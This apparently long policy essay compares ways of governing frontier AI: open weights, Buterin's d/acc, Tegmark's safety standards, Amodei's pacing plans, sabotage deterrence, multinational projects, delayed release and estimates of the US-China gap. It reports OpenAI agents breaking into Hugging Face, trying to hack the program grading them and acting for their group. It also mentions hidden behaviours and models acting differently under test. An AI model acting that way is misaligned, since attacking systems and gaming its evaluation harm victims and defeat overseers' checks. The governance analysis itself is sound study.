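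Hayek's argument supports less than people who cite it sometimes claim. A farmer or a nurse can apply local knowledge through a service that somebody else runs, so the argument supports widespread use and some freedom to adapt a model, but not necessarily private copies. AI might also collect and process local knowledge far better than any planner Hayek had in mind. That would weaken his argument but not Berlin's, since more information wouldn't settle how much liberty to give up for security. Mill's argument requires experiments that are independent of one another. A thousand adapted versions of one open model share whatever errors and attitudes came from its original training, so they may be less varied than five models trained separately by five companies.

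### A copy that nobody can take back

John Locke wrote in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a person does not really own something that another may rightfully take whenever he pleases. By that test, a subscriber to an AI service owns very little, because the supplier can raise the price, retire the model, change its behaviour or refuse a request. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them unchanged for as long as the hardware lasts.

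Businesses have practical reasons to want broad access, because a supplier can change or refuse a service they depend on. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI changed how outside software connected to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. Refusals can matter more than changes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, Axios reports, commercial closed models refused the job on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. A safety rule that was reasonable for most customers had hindered the victim of an attack. Suppliers and governments have also cut off whole groups of users.

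Owning a copy of a model has limits. If nobody else can alter the copy, the developer can't repair it. The developer may have trained in a flaw or a hidden behaviour before publishing the model, and the owner can't find it by inspecting the weights alone. But the owner can at least test the copy, knowing that it won't change.

Meta's record shows that the supply of new open weights can be uncertain. In a letter on "personal superintelligence" published a year after his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg suggested that Meta would be thoughtful about what it made open, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. Early in 2026, Meta cited safety when it declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model, eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported.

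On 10 August 2026 Meta changed course again and released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough for a laptop, along with an essay by Zuckerberg. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, reports his complaint that American restrictions benefit foreign labs. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. A hospital that had planned around Meta's openness in 2024 would have had to deal with two years of changes in Meta's policy.

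### Spreading the means of defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, fears that AI would remove the practical limits on tyranny. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he noted that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and worried that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, rule a whole country. He also asked his followers on three platforms whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have, they would rather see one body monopolise it or the whole world wait ten years. They overwhelmingly chose to wait, whichever monopolist he named. His followers don't represent the public, but the result suggests that some people who like technology would prefer delay to a trusted monopoly.

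Buterin proposes "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. He wants people to build technologies that protect better than they attack and don't require a central authority, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software, and tools that help people tell truth from falsehood. He argues that liberal societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that where attack is easy, people eventually accept a strongman who promises protection.

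A pandemic shows how this could protect liberty. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes an outbreak in 2042, when people carry cheap air testers and buildings filter their air. Suppose filtering has cut the number of people each patient infects from four to two. If 60% of people then wear masks or stay at home when their testers prompt them to, and so infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks without a lockdown or a vaccine mandate. The 60% is Buterin's figure, and the other numbers are illustrative.

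Buterin argues that decentralisation, defence and acceleration are needed together. Without defence, decentralised acceleration leaves everyone exposed until a protector takes control. Centralised defence fails when the central authority is the source of danger, as he thinks happened in parts of the official response to Covid. Decentralised defence without acceleration gives up large benefits and lets those who accelerate anyway get ahead.

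Critics concerned with AI safety told Buterin that d/acc might need decades, while superintelligence might arrive in a few years. He found this the most compelling objection and added two stopgaps in 2025. The first is legal liability for users, with some for companies that deploy or develop AI. Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks would perhaps be liable too, which would give them a reason to secure it. The second is a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every device or none, so nobody could exempt a particular army.

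The emergency switch fits awkwardly with a philosophy based on distrust of central control, since three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI. Buterin limits the danger by exempting consumer devices and treating the measure as temporary. He expects a laptop to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. D/acc also does not imply that developers should publish every model. A general-purpose model can write a security patch or an attack, and Buterin complains that many enthusiasts for "decentralized AI" pay too little attention to defence.

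### Leadership through use

In an open letter on model weights signed on 24 July 2026, Microsoft and 24 other organisations argue that the world will judge America's leadership in AI by how far the technology spreads into the country's factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, not by whether America has the single best model. Their reasoning resembles Adam Smith's criticism of the mercantilists for equating a nation's wealth with its stock of gold instead of with what its people can produce and consume.

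Supporters say open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. An organisation can use a small specialised model for routine work and save an expensive one for hard problems. More suppliers also mean lower prices and less risk of dependence on one company. They also argue that open weights improve security because many researchers can look for flaws, defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and a few closed models would be single points of failure.

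They ask policymakers to do four things:

- widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws instead of broad limits on distillation.

The launch signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and two non-profits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google were absent at launch but soon joined, and by 3 August Microsoft's published list also included Amazon, Intel, SpaceX and Siemens. Anthropic stayed out. Axios reports that Amodei is cautious because the loss of control after release matters more as models get stronger. The signatories did not call for abolishing closed models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just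 used his first ever X post*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier.

The letter's main historical evidence is open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison works well for cost and competition, but less well for safety. Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights the way a programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and publish a correction. The original developer also can't make people who have altered their copies accept a repair.

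AI also spreads through ready-made services, which have reached more people than downloadable open weights. In January 2026, Brookings cited research by MIT and Georgia Tech that found closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models were often cheaper and nearly as good.

Of the five arguments, this one has the weakest connection to liberal values, because any government can make it. Widespread use of AI in factories makes a country richer whether or not its people can remove their rulers. Lichtenberg reports that a week before the letter, China's president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and offered training places to developing countries.

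### Four versions of broad access

"Broad access" can mean at least four policies, and the July letter touches on all of them. It praises open weights, supports having many companies at the frontier, refers to American sovereignty, and calls for more compute for researchers.

With open weights, anyone can download a model. When closed firms compete, they keep their weights private, but customers have real alternatives. National capability means a country can train or at least run advanced models without another country's permission. Publicly owned compute means a public body owns data centres and gives time on them to universities, small companies or public services.

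| Argument | Open weights | Competing closed firms | National capability | Publicly owned compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power checks power | Partly: rivals get the model but may lack compute | Partly: firms check one another, but one government can command them all | Between countries, not within them | If the operator is independent of ministers |
| Many experiments | Yes, though often from a few original models | Partly: the firms decide what users can change | Partly: each country may follow a single plan | Yes, if many kinds of users get time |
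| A secure copy | Yes, for the current model | No: customers can only switch | For the state, not its citizens | Partly: the state becomes the landlord |
| Spread of defence | Partly: attackers get the same model | Partly: firms can screen users but may refuse defenders | Partly: it depends on whom the state protects | Yes, if it funds defensive work |
| Leadership through use | Yes | Yes | For countries with enough skill and money | Partly: it helps research more than everyday use |

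None of the four satisfies every argument. Competing closed firms do better than advocates of openness usually admit, since they support both rivalry and widespread use, but they don't help a customer whom all of them refuse. National capability is the most ambiguous for liberal values, because it would free a small democracy from dependence on American or Chinese suppliers, but also a dictator who wanted his own censored model.

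Konwinski's proposal is closest to publicly owned compute. He wants a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that gives leading scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute, advanced models and operational support. Researchers could then work at the frontier without joining a private lab. He rejects "openness at all costs" and accepts that the commons wouldn't match the largest labs' budgets, though he hopes limited resources would lead its researchers to ideas those labs overlook. He has a stake in this, since he co-founded both Databricks and Perplexity, which signed the July letter.

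A commons could give regulators independent experts, which would answer Howard's worry about officials who have to rely on the labs. It would offer less protection against dependence, because somebody must decide who gets time on the machines. Asawa and Gonzalez, who propose similar institutions, point out that frontier labs first set out to do something like this, then needed so much money that they added profit-making companies. They therefore want governments, industry and philanthropists to guarantee the funding permanently. They would also let trusted researchers examine a model's internals without publishing the weights.

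### Who steps in when something goes wrong

A critic might accept all five arguments and still object that decentralisation works only inside a framework that can coordinate people and settle disputes. In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers raises this objection against groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which want to give communities authority over the AI that affects them. He asks which community would hold that authority, and who would stop a few articulate activists from speaking for it. Small community-owned models also need someone to pay for compute, set technical standards and decide what happens when communities disagree over data.

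Chalmers prefers a tradition that runs from Madison through Alexis de Tocqueville to the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Tocqueville admired the many overlapping associations of 19th-century America because a person could appeal from one to another and none had authority over anyone's whole life. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In eastern Spain, for example, local associations divide each canal's water and monitor their own members, and a court in Valencia settles disputes between communities.

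The equivalent for AI would let medical boards, insurers and public buyers set conditions for AI in their own fields, while governments handled problems such as dangerous capabilities and the security of frontier weights. Oncologists who use AI in cancer care learn things about it that a central regulator doesn't know. Chalmers concedes that frontier development would still be concentrated in a handful of labs.

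Most of the advocates can accept this objection. Madison's rival offices all belonged to one constitution, Howard relies on courts to enforce liability, and Buterin wants an emergency switch. The objection is a bigger problem for open weights. Ostrom's irrigators could see who was taking too much water and punish them, but nobody can see who is running a downloaded model, and no court can recall the file. A framework for open weights therefore has to apply before release or focus on what people later do with the models in hospitals, laboratories and computer networks, where others can observe the effects.

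### Openness in other companies' layers

Brookings says that today's large internet companies championed openness while they were growing, then closed their systems once they dominated. It warns that the same could happen with AI data, compute and models. The July letter concentrates on models. By Brookings' figures, three companies hold roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. The three largest cloud providers, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all signed the letter, as did Nvidia, whose CUDA software, which most AI developers use to program its chips, remains proprietary. Free models increase demand for the cloud services and chips that these companies sell.

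OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, because they signed even though both sell closed models. But the letter makes requests of policymakers and doesn't commit any signatory to publish anything, so they gave up little by signing. Anthropic's refusal to sign also suits its business. Since almost every company's position suits its business, we can't tell who is right from their motives. A start-up benefits from a free model whatever Nvidia's reasons for wanting it to exist.

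The objection is more useful for showing what the letter leaves out. Its signatories predict that open weights will create competition in cloud services and chips as well as in models, but they propose no rule to bring that about. Their request for more compute for start-ups and researchers could send public money to the same cloud companies. A hospital could choose among dozens of open models and still have only three large cloud companies to run them, and nothing in the letter would make it cheaper to switch between those companies.

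## Proposals for shared control, restraint or delayed release

Both a Western lead and wide access require an authority that doesn't yet exist, in the first case to restrain the leader and in the second to step in when a copy of a model does harm. Several groups have tried to design one. Some would hold every developer back until the technology is safer. Other proposals are to let rival states keep one another in check, to build a frontier model jointly, or to publish American models after a delay. Governments tried two similar bargains with nuclear technology.

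### Two offers from the nuclear age

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a system of international control. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every mine and plant capable of producing material for a bomb, and inspect all other atomic activities. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

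The plan failed because of the order of those steps. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and abandon its own bomb programme while the United States still had a monopoly. It wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle inspection later, which would have left the United States trusting a closed state. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

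President Eisenhower made a more modest offer in December 1953. Under Atoms for Peace, nuclear countries would contribute uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency opened in 1957, though much of the sharing went through direct deals between governments. Dozens of countries received reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the deal did not require international inspection. Atoms for Peace spread the ability to build a bomb, but it also created the agency whose inspectors check whether countries are building one.

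### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that racing to build AGI is more dangerous than coming second. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he says that an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, whereas in a "suicide race" both sides lose massively if either reaches the goal. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that most work on making models behave has taught them not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company with a good secret plan should share it because, if the company loses the race, it will be better off if the winner can control its AGI.

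The strength of this argument depends on how likely a loss of control is. If it's nearly certain, winning is worthless and a country should stay out of the race whatever its rivals do. If it's one in ten, a government that expects its rival to build AGI anyway may decide to race, since staying out would still expose it to much of that risk, and to the rival as well. Joining increases the risk, because both sides then take less care over safety. Such a government might still prefer that nobody raced, but it would want some assurance that the other side would hold back too, and Baruch's plan failed on this point.

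Tegmark tries to avoid that problem by having each government act at home first, for its own protection. He would let developers go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. National regulators would set safety standards, as they do for medicines and aircraft, with tougher rules for more dangerous products. AGI would have to wait until its developer could give a quantitative safety guarantee. Tegmark compares this to the rule for nuclear reactors, whose builders must show a risk of meltdown below 0.0001% a year. For systems that might escape control, the standards would cover development as well as sale. Once Washington and Beijing had each done this, they would have a reason to align their rules.

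Under Tegmark's plan, national regulators would control what developers may build, and nobody would control AGI for the time being. This protects government by consent in one important sense, because no company could make an irreversible decision for everyone. Tegmark wants all of humanity to have a say in its future, but he also expects America and China to end up "jointly strong-arming" the rest of the world into following their standards, which would give people in Brazil or Kenya very little say.

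Measurement is another weak point. Engineers can estimate how often a jet engine fails because they know how it will be used and can test it under those conditions. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. Tegmark's standards also leave a political gap, because they test whether people can control a system, and a surveillance network that reliably obeys the police would pass. He says that today's military AI is tool AI. His plan might keep AI under human control and still leave a dictator in power.

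### Pacing the frontier

By July 2026, many people inside the leading companies wanted the option of slowing down. That month, employees sent Washington a letter about automated AI development, "Pacing the Frontier". Its reasoning, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), is that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the tools for a slowdown in place in case one became necessary, but were not asking for one immediately.

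A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face had also shaken Altman, who said developers might have to pace their work so that society could "harden around" new capabilities. The letter's signatories did not say which authority should bind the companies, or whether voters or only experts would decide when it acted.

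Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan of his own in September. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had sacrificed themselves for their group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

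- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with supervisors who work among their staff.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

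Anthropic immediately committed to outside evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), welcomed this but reported that neither company had given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators who see only what a company chooses to show them can't verify whether it is keeping its promises.

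Amodei had worried about racing long before he argued for a Western lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes his 2017 warning that an American-Chinese AI race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He nevertheless thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. According to Semafor's summary of his view in January 2026, democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he thought that current models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

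TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Anthropic's CEO as still wanting to keep the lead "as large as possible" to give democracies room to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the means are still chip controls and measures against model theft and distillation. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that American developers might use part of a lead to work on safety. His September essay sets out a plan for doing so, and it changes his position on how fast to go much more than his position on who should lead.

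Amodei wrote in a follow-up essay in November that American labs were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A slowdown that set democracies back a year or two would erase that lead if China kept its pace. Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat too, since its developers learn from American models, and tighter chip controls might slow it further, but nobody knows by how much. More fundamentally, Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* why we should assume that the leading country will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and armies.

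Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Freedom Bunker describes the limit on self-improvement as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a new frontier model could help with research on its successors. Even if training were instant, this would allow only four to six generations a year in which each model helped to build the next. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day version for itself, which would allow 26. The exemption for safety research leaves a loophole, because work on understanding a model can also reveal how to make it more capable.

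The waiting period would give public officials power over companies that might otherwise decide alone how fast to go. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should police itself at all, and Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a great deal about making AI behave but nothing about restraining the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep others out. Courts and published reasons for each delay would partly address his concerns. Rules that apply only above a high level of capability would also help, although they would still leave the established labs with most of the expertise.

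### What Washington and Beijing can check

Amodei's third step is the hardest. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that he imagines four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of them is a speed limit on self-improvement, which he compares to SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped numbers of nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but an outside observer can't tell whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where the other side couldn't reliably detect them. An AI agreement that followed this precedent would start with things that each government can observe in the other's territory, such as large data centres, and would need inspectors for anything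 more.

Both governments reacted badly to the September essay. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). A Fudan University centre had already voiced suspicion in June, noting in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days before it raised the idea of slowing down. Even a reader in Beijing who trusted Amodei's motives would see that he wanted China to accept limits while America kept its chips, which is close to what Baruch asked of the Soviet Union.

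After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called simply an AI dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries had a modest precedent in their November 2024 agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI (The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, 2026). Their next exchange was due by November 2026. At the end of that month, the steps Amodei applauded were still those from September, a hotline and encouragement of further cooperation.

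A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a war, though it wouldn't limit anyone's AI. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments also use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. They could do this before agreeing on a limit, and neither would first have to give up its place in the race, as Baruch's plan had required Moscow to do.

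### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, rely on threats to restrain rivals that do not trust each other. They argue that no major power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. The threatened power would spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for instance by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it might openly attack the power supply or bomb the data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try to gain a monopoly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the AI superpowers' position. They would make this deterrence more stable by spelling out which actions would bring which response and by building data centres far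 from cities. They would also keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, so they do not favour wide access.

Each power would control its own AI, but its rivals could in effect veto its supremacy. This would limit states' power over one another and, unlike Amodei's containment, would restrain Washington as well as Beijing. But it wouldn't stop governments from repressing their own people, which is Amodei's objection to any balance of power between countries. The threat of sabotage would also give governments a reason to put their labs under military secrecy, making it harder for courts, journalists and voters to learn what the labs were doing.

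The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because of timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that is hard to miss, whereas sabotage has to come before a rival has won. A government must therefore judge from outside when an ordinary training run has become a bid for domination. It could act too late to stop the rival, or so early that it attacks a civilian industry for no good reason. The Cairo Review warns that this uncertainty could itself prompt strikes on data centres. It could also lead Beijing, if it believed that American companies were close to AGI, to move against Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Blame is also hard to assign. Hugging Face spent days dealing with an attack before OpenAI disclosed that the agents responsible were its own. A government that found its best training run ruined might not know whether a rival, a criminal or its own model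 had done it.

### Building a frontier model together

Countries without a frontier developer gain little from a balance between Washington and Beijing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that such countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they use American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, degrade the service or cut them off, but without those systems their economies and armies fall behind. The memo proposes that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", build a frontier model together.

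Countries can save money by sharing the cost of training a model, which is the same however many of them use it. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. A partnership would have a few central research sites and draw on data centres in member countries. Governments would oversee it but leave daily decisions to appointed managers. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people. They would either share the licensing rights equally or divide the benefits according to what each had contributed. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish the weights.

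If the proposal worked, the members' governments would hold the model weights and have a say in the rules. The world would also have a third source of frontier models, which would serve pluralism. Abecassis and colleagues add that partners with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. Whether citizens gained as much as their governments would depend on who joined. The memo appeals to democratic values, but it defines bridge powers by their talent, data and computing power, so a rich autocracy could qualify.

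The gap in computing power is enormous. By the memo's count, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Half a million chips would be a big improvement, but they would be split among five sites and also needed for other work. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. They caution that the underlying figures are unreliable. Amodei had expected runs to cost $5 to $10 billion as early as 2026, four to nine times their estimate for that year.

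They reply that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier on much smaller budgets, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than America and China. Bringing many of them home would be expensive but possible. Chips would be harder to get, because the partnership would have to buy them from American companies. It would therefore need the US government's permission to start, even though it is meant to end dependence on that government.

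Including the United States would solve that problem but raise the question of how to stop the largest partner from running everything. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought look for an answer in Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. They think it shows that the United States and its allies can jointly own a commercially and strategically important technology, and do better than the United States would alone.

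Intelsat's founding agreement in 1964 tied votes to investment. The United States had 61%, western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together 8.5%. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the United States could block any such decision but needed partners to pass one. A later agreement, in force from 1973, tied shares to each member's use of the satellites and capped any one member's vote at 40%.

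Suppose an AI project used the 1964 shares to pay for the $20.6 billion computing cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028. America would pay about $12.6 billion, and a country with a 2% share would pay $412 million. If the model earned $30 billion a year after costs, that country would receive $600 million a year. If America wanted to cut off a country that had displeased it, America, Canada, Japan and Australia together would be four points short of the required vote, so some Europeans would have to agree. That requirement would limit America's power, and no foreign customer of an American AI company has such protection today. But poor countries that couldn't invest would get neither votes nor income unless the founders reserved some for them.

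The United States had good reasons to share satellites, since a global network needs ground stations and customers abroad. In AI, its partners' main leverage would be the Dutch machines and the Taiwanese and Korean factories that chip production depends on. If the United States came to make all of its chips and chipmaking machines at home, it could leave the partnership or demand new terms. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat during the Cold War and set up its own network in 1971. An AI version of Intelsat would probably bring allies into a Western lead without ending the race with China. Putting all the allies' best developers into one project would also remove the competition among them.

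### Publishing after a delay

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, wants to spread American open-weight models without giving up the American lead. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which it published in October 2026, proposes giving American labs the antitrust safe harbour they want, meaning a promise that the government won't treat their cooperation against security threats, including model theft and distillation, as illegal collusion. In return, any lab that claimed this protection would publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

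Under delayed release, labs would keep their newest systems, evaluators would decide what was safe to publish, and users would get copies that nobody could take back. That would protect pluralism below the frontier, and a hospital could plan around the release schedule, which it couldn't do with Meta's changes of mind. It would also give people an alternative to Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute cites 2025 research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet or the Uyghurs.

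The paper concedes that delayed release works only under narrow conditions. A release must be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the lab's main business. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, which the paper cites, the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by only four to seven months on hacking tasks. On those tasks, an American model published 12 months after it reached the frontier would be five to eight months behind the Chinese ones. A model published after three months would be ahead of them, but it would also make nearly the latest hacking abilities publicly available. Labs could publish smaller models, or try to remove the dangerous skills first, though this would make the models somewhat less useful.

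Atoms for Peace shows the risk of relying on the test before release. Canada could at least have refused to sell India another reactor, but a lab that has published a model's weights can withhold only the next version. A lab that valued its secrets more than legal permission to cooperate could also decline the deal and publish nothing.

The safe harbour needs careful limits. Congress could let labs share information about thefts and still forbid them to discuss prices or release dates. But Amodei also wants companies to have legal room to agree to slow down. Such an agreement would largely concern when to build and release new models, and competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making such agreements at their customers' expense.

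## Whether a lead can be kept, and what trying to keep it does

The size of American labs' lead over China determines whether they can slow down, or publish their older models, without falling behind. Estimates from 2026 range from two to nine months, largely because analysts compare different things.

### How long the lead is

Most estimates of the gap look backwards. An analyst takes the trailing side's best score and finds out when the frontier first reached it. A forward-looking estimate, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is of how long that side will take to reach today's frontier. This forecast is less certain, but a government needs it to decide whether it can wait. The forward-looking gap can also be much larger. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that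 scores models on a wide range of tests. In June, GLM-5.2 from China's Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and nobody knew how long Zhipu would need to gain another nine points.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch likens this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and April 2026. A rival improving at OpenAI's pace would therefore need about eight months to gain 8 points, twice the four-month lag.

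Comparing open models with closed ones differs from comparing China with the West. The best open models are mostly Chinese, but Alibaba has kept Qwen 4 closed, and American companies publish weights too. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from late 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months.

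*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models' hacking ability on 70 separate tasks and on simulated company networks. On the tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to 10 months. AISI warned that the result doesn't carry over to other abilities, and that open models might not repeat the jump that the best closed ones had made in April. That caution looks justified. In tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at writing attacks against a web browser but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a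 wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

The highest recent estimate is also the least well supported. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* starts from a September estimate of three to six months and projects that the gap could grow to nine if American companies get better at stopping distillation. It doesn't explain how it arrived at nine, and it applies Epoch's result on hacking to AI in general. The engineer Sebastian Raschka gets a lower figure by using the same measure throughout. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese-language summary of his work, reports that open models have mostly been two to six months behind at release.

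| Date (2026) | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| July | AISI | Leading open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Best open model and the closed frontier, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Late in the year | 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models, many tests | 6.5 months |
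| Late November | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, a projection | Up to 9 months |
| Late November | Tom's Hardware, citing Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Intelligence Index | 65 against 47 |
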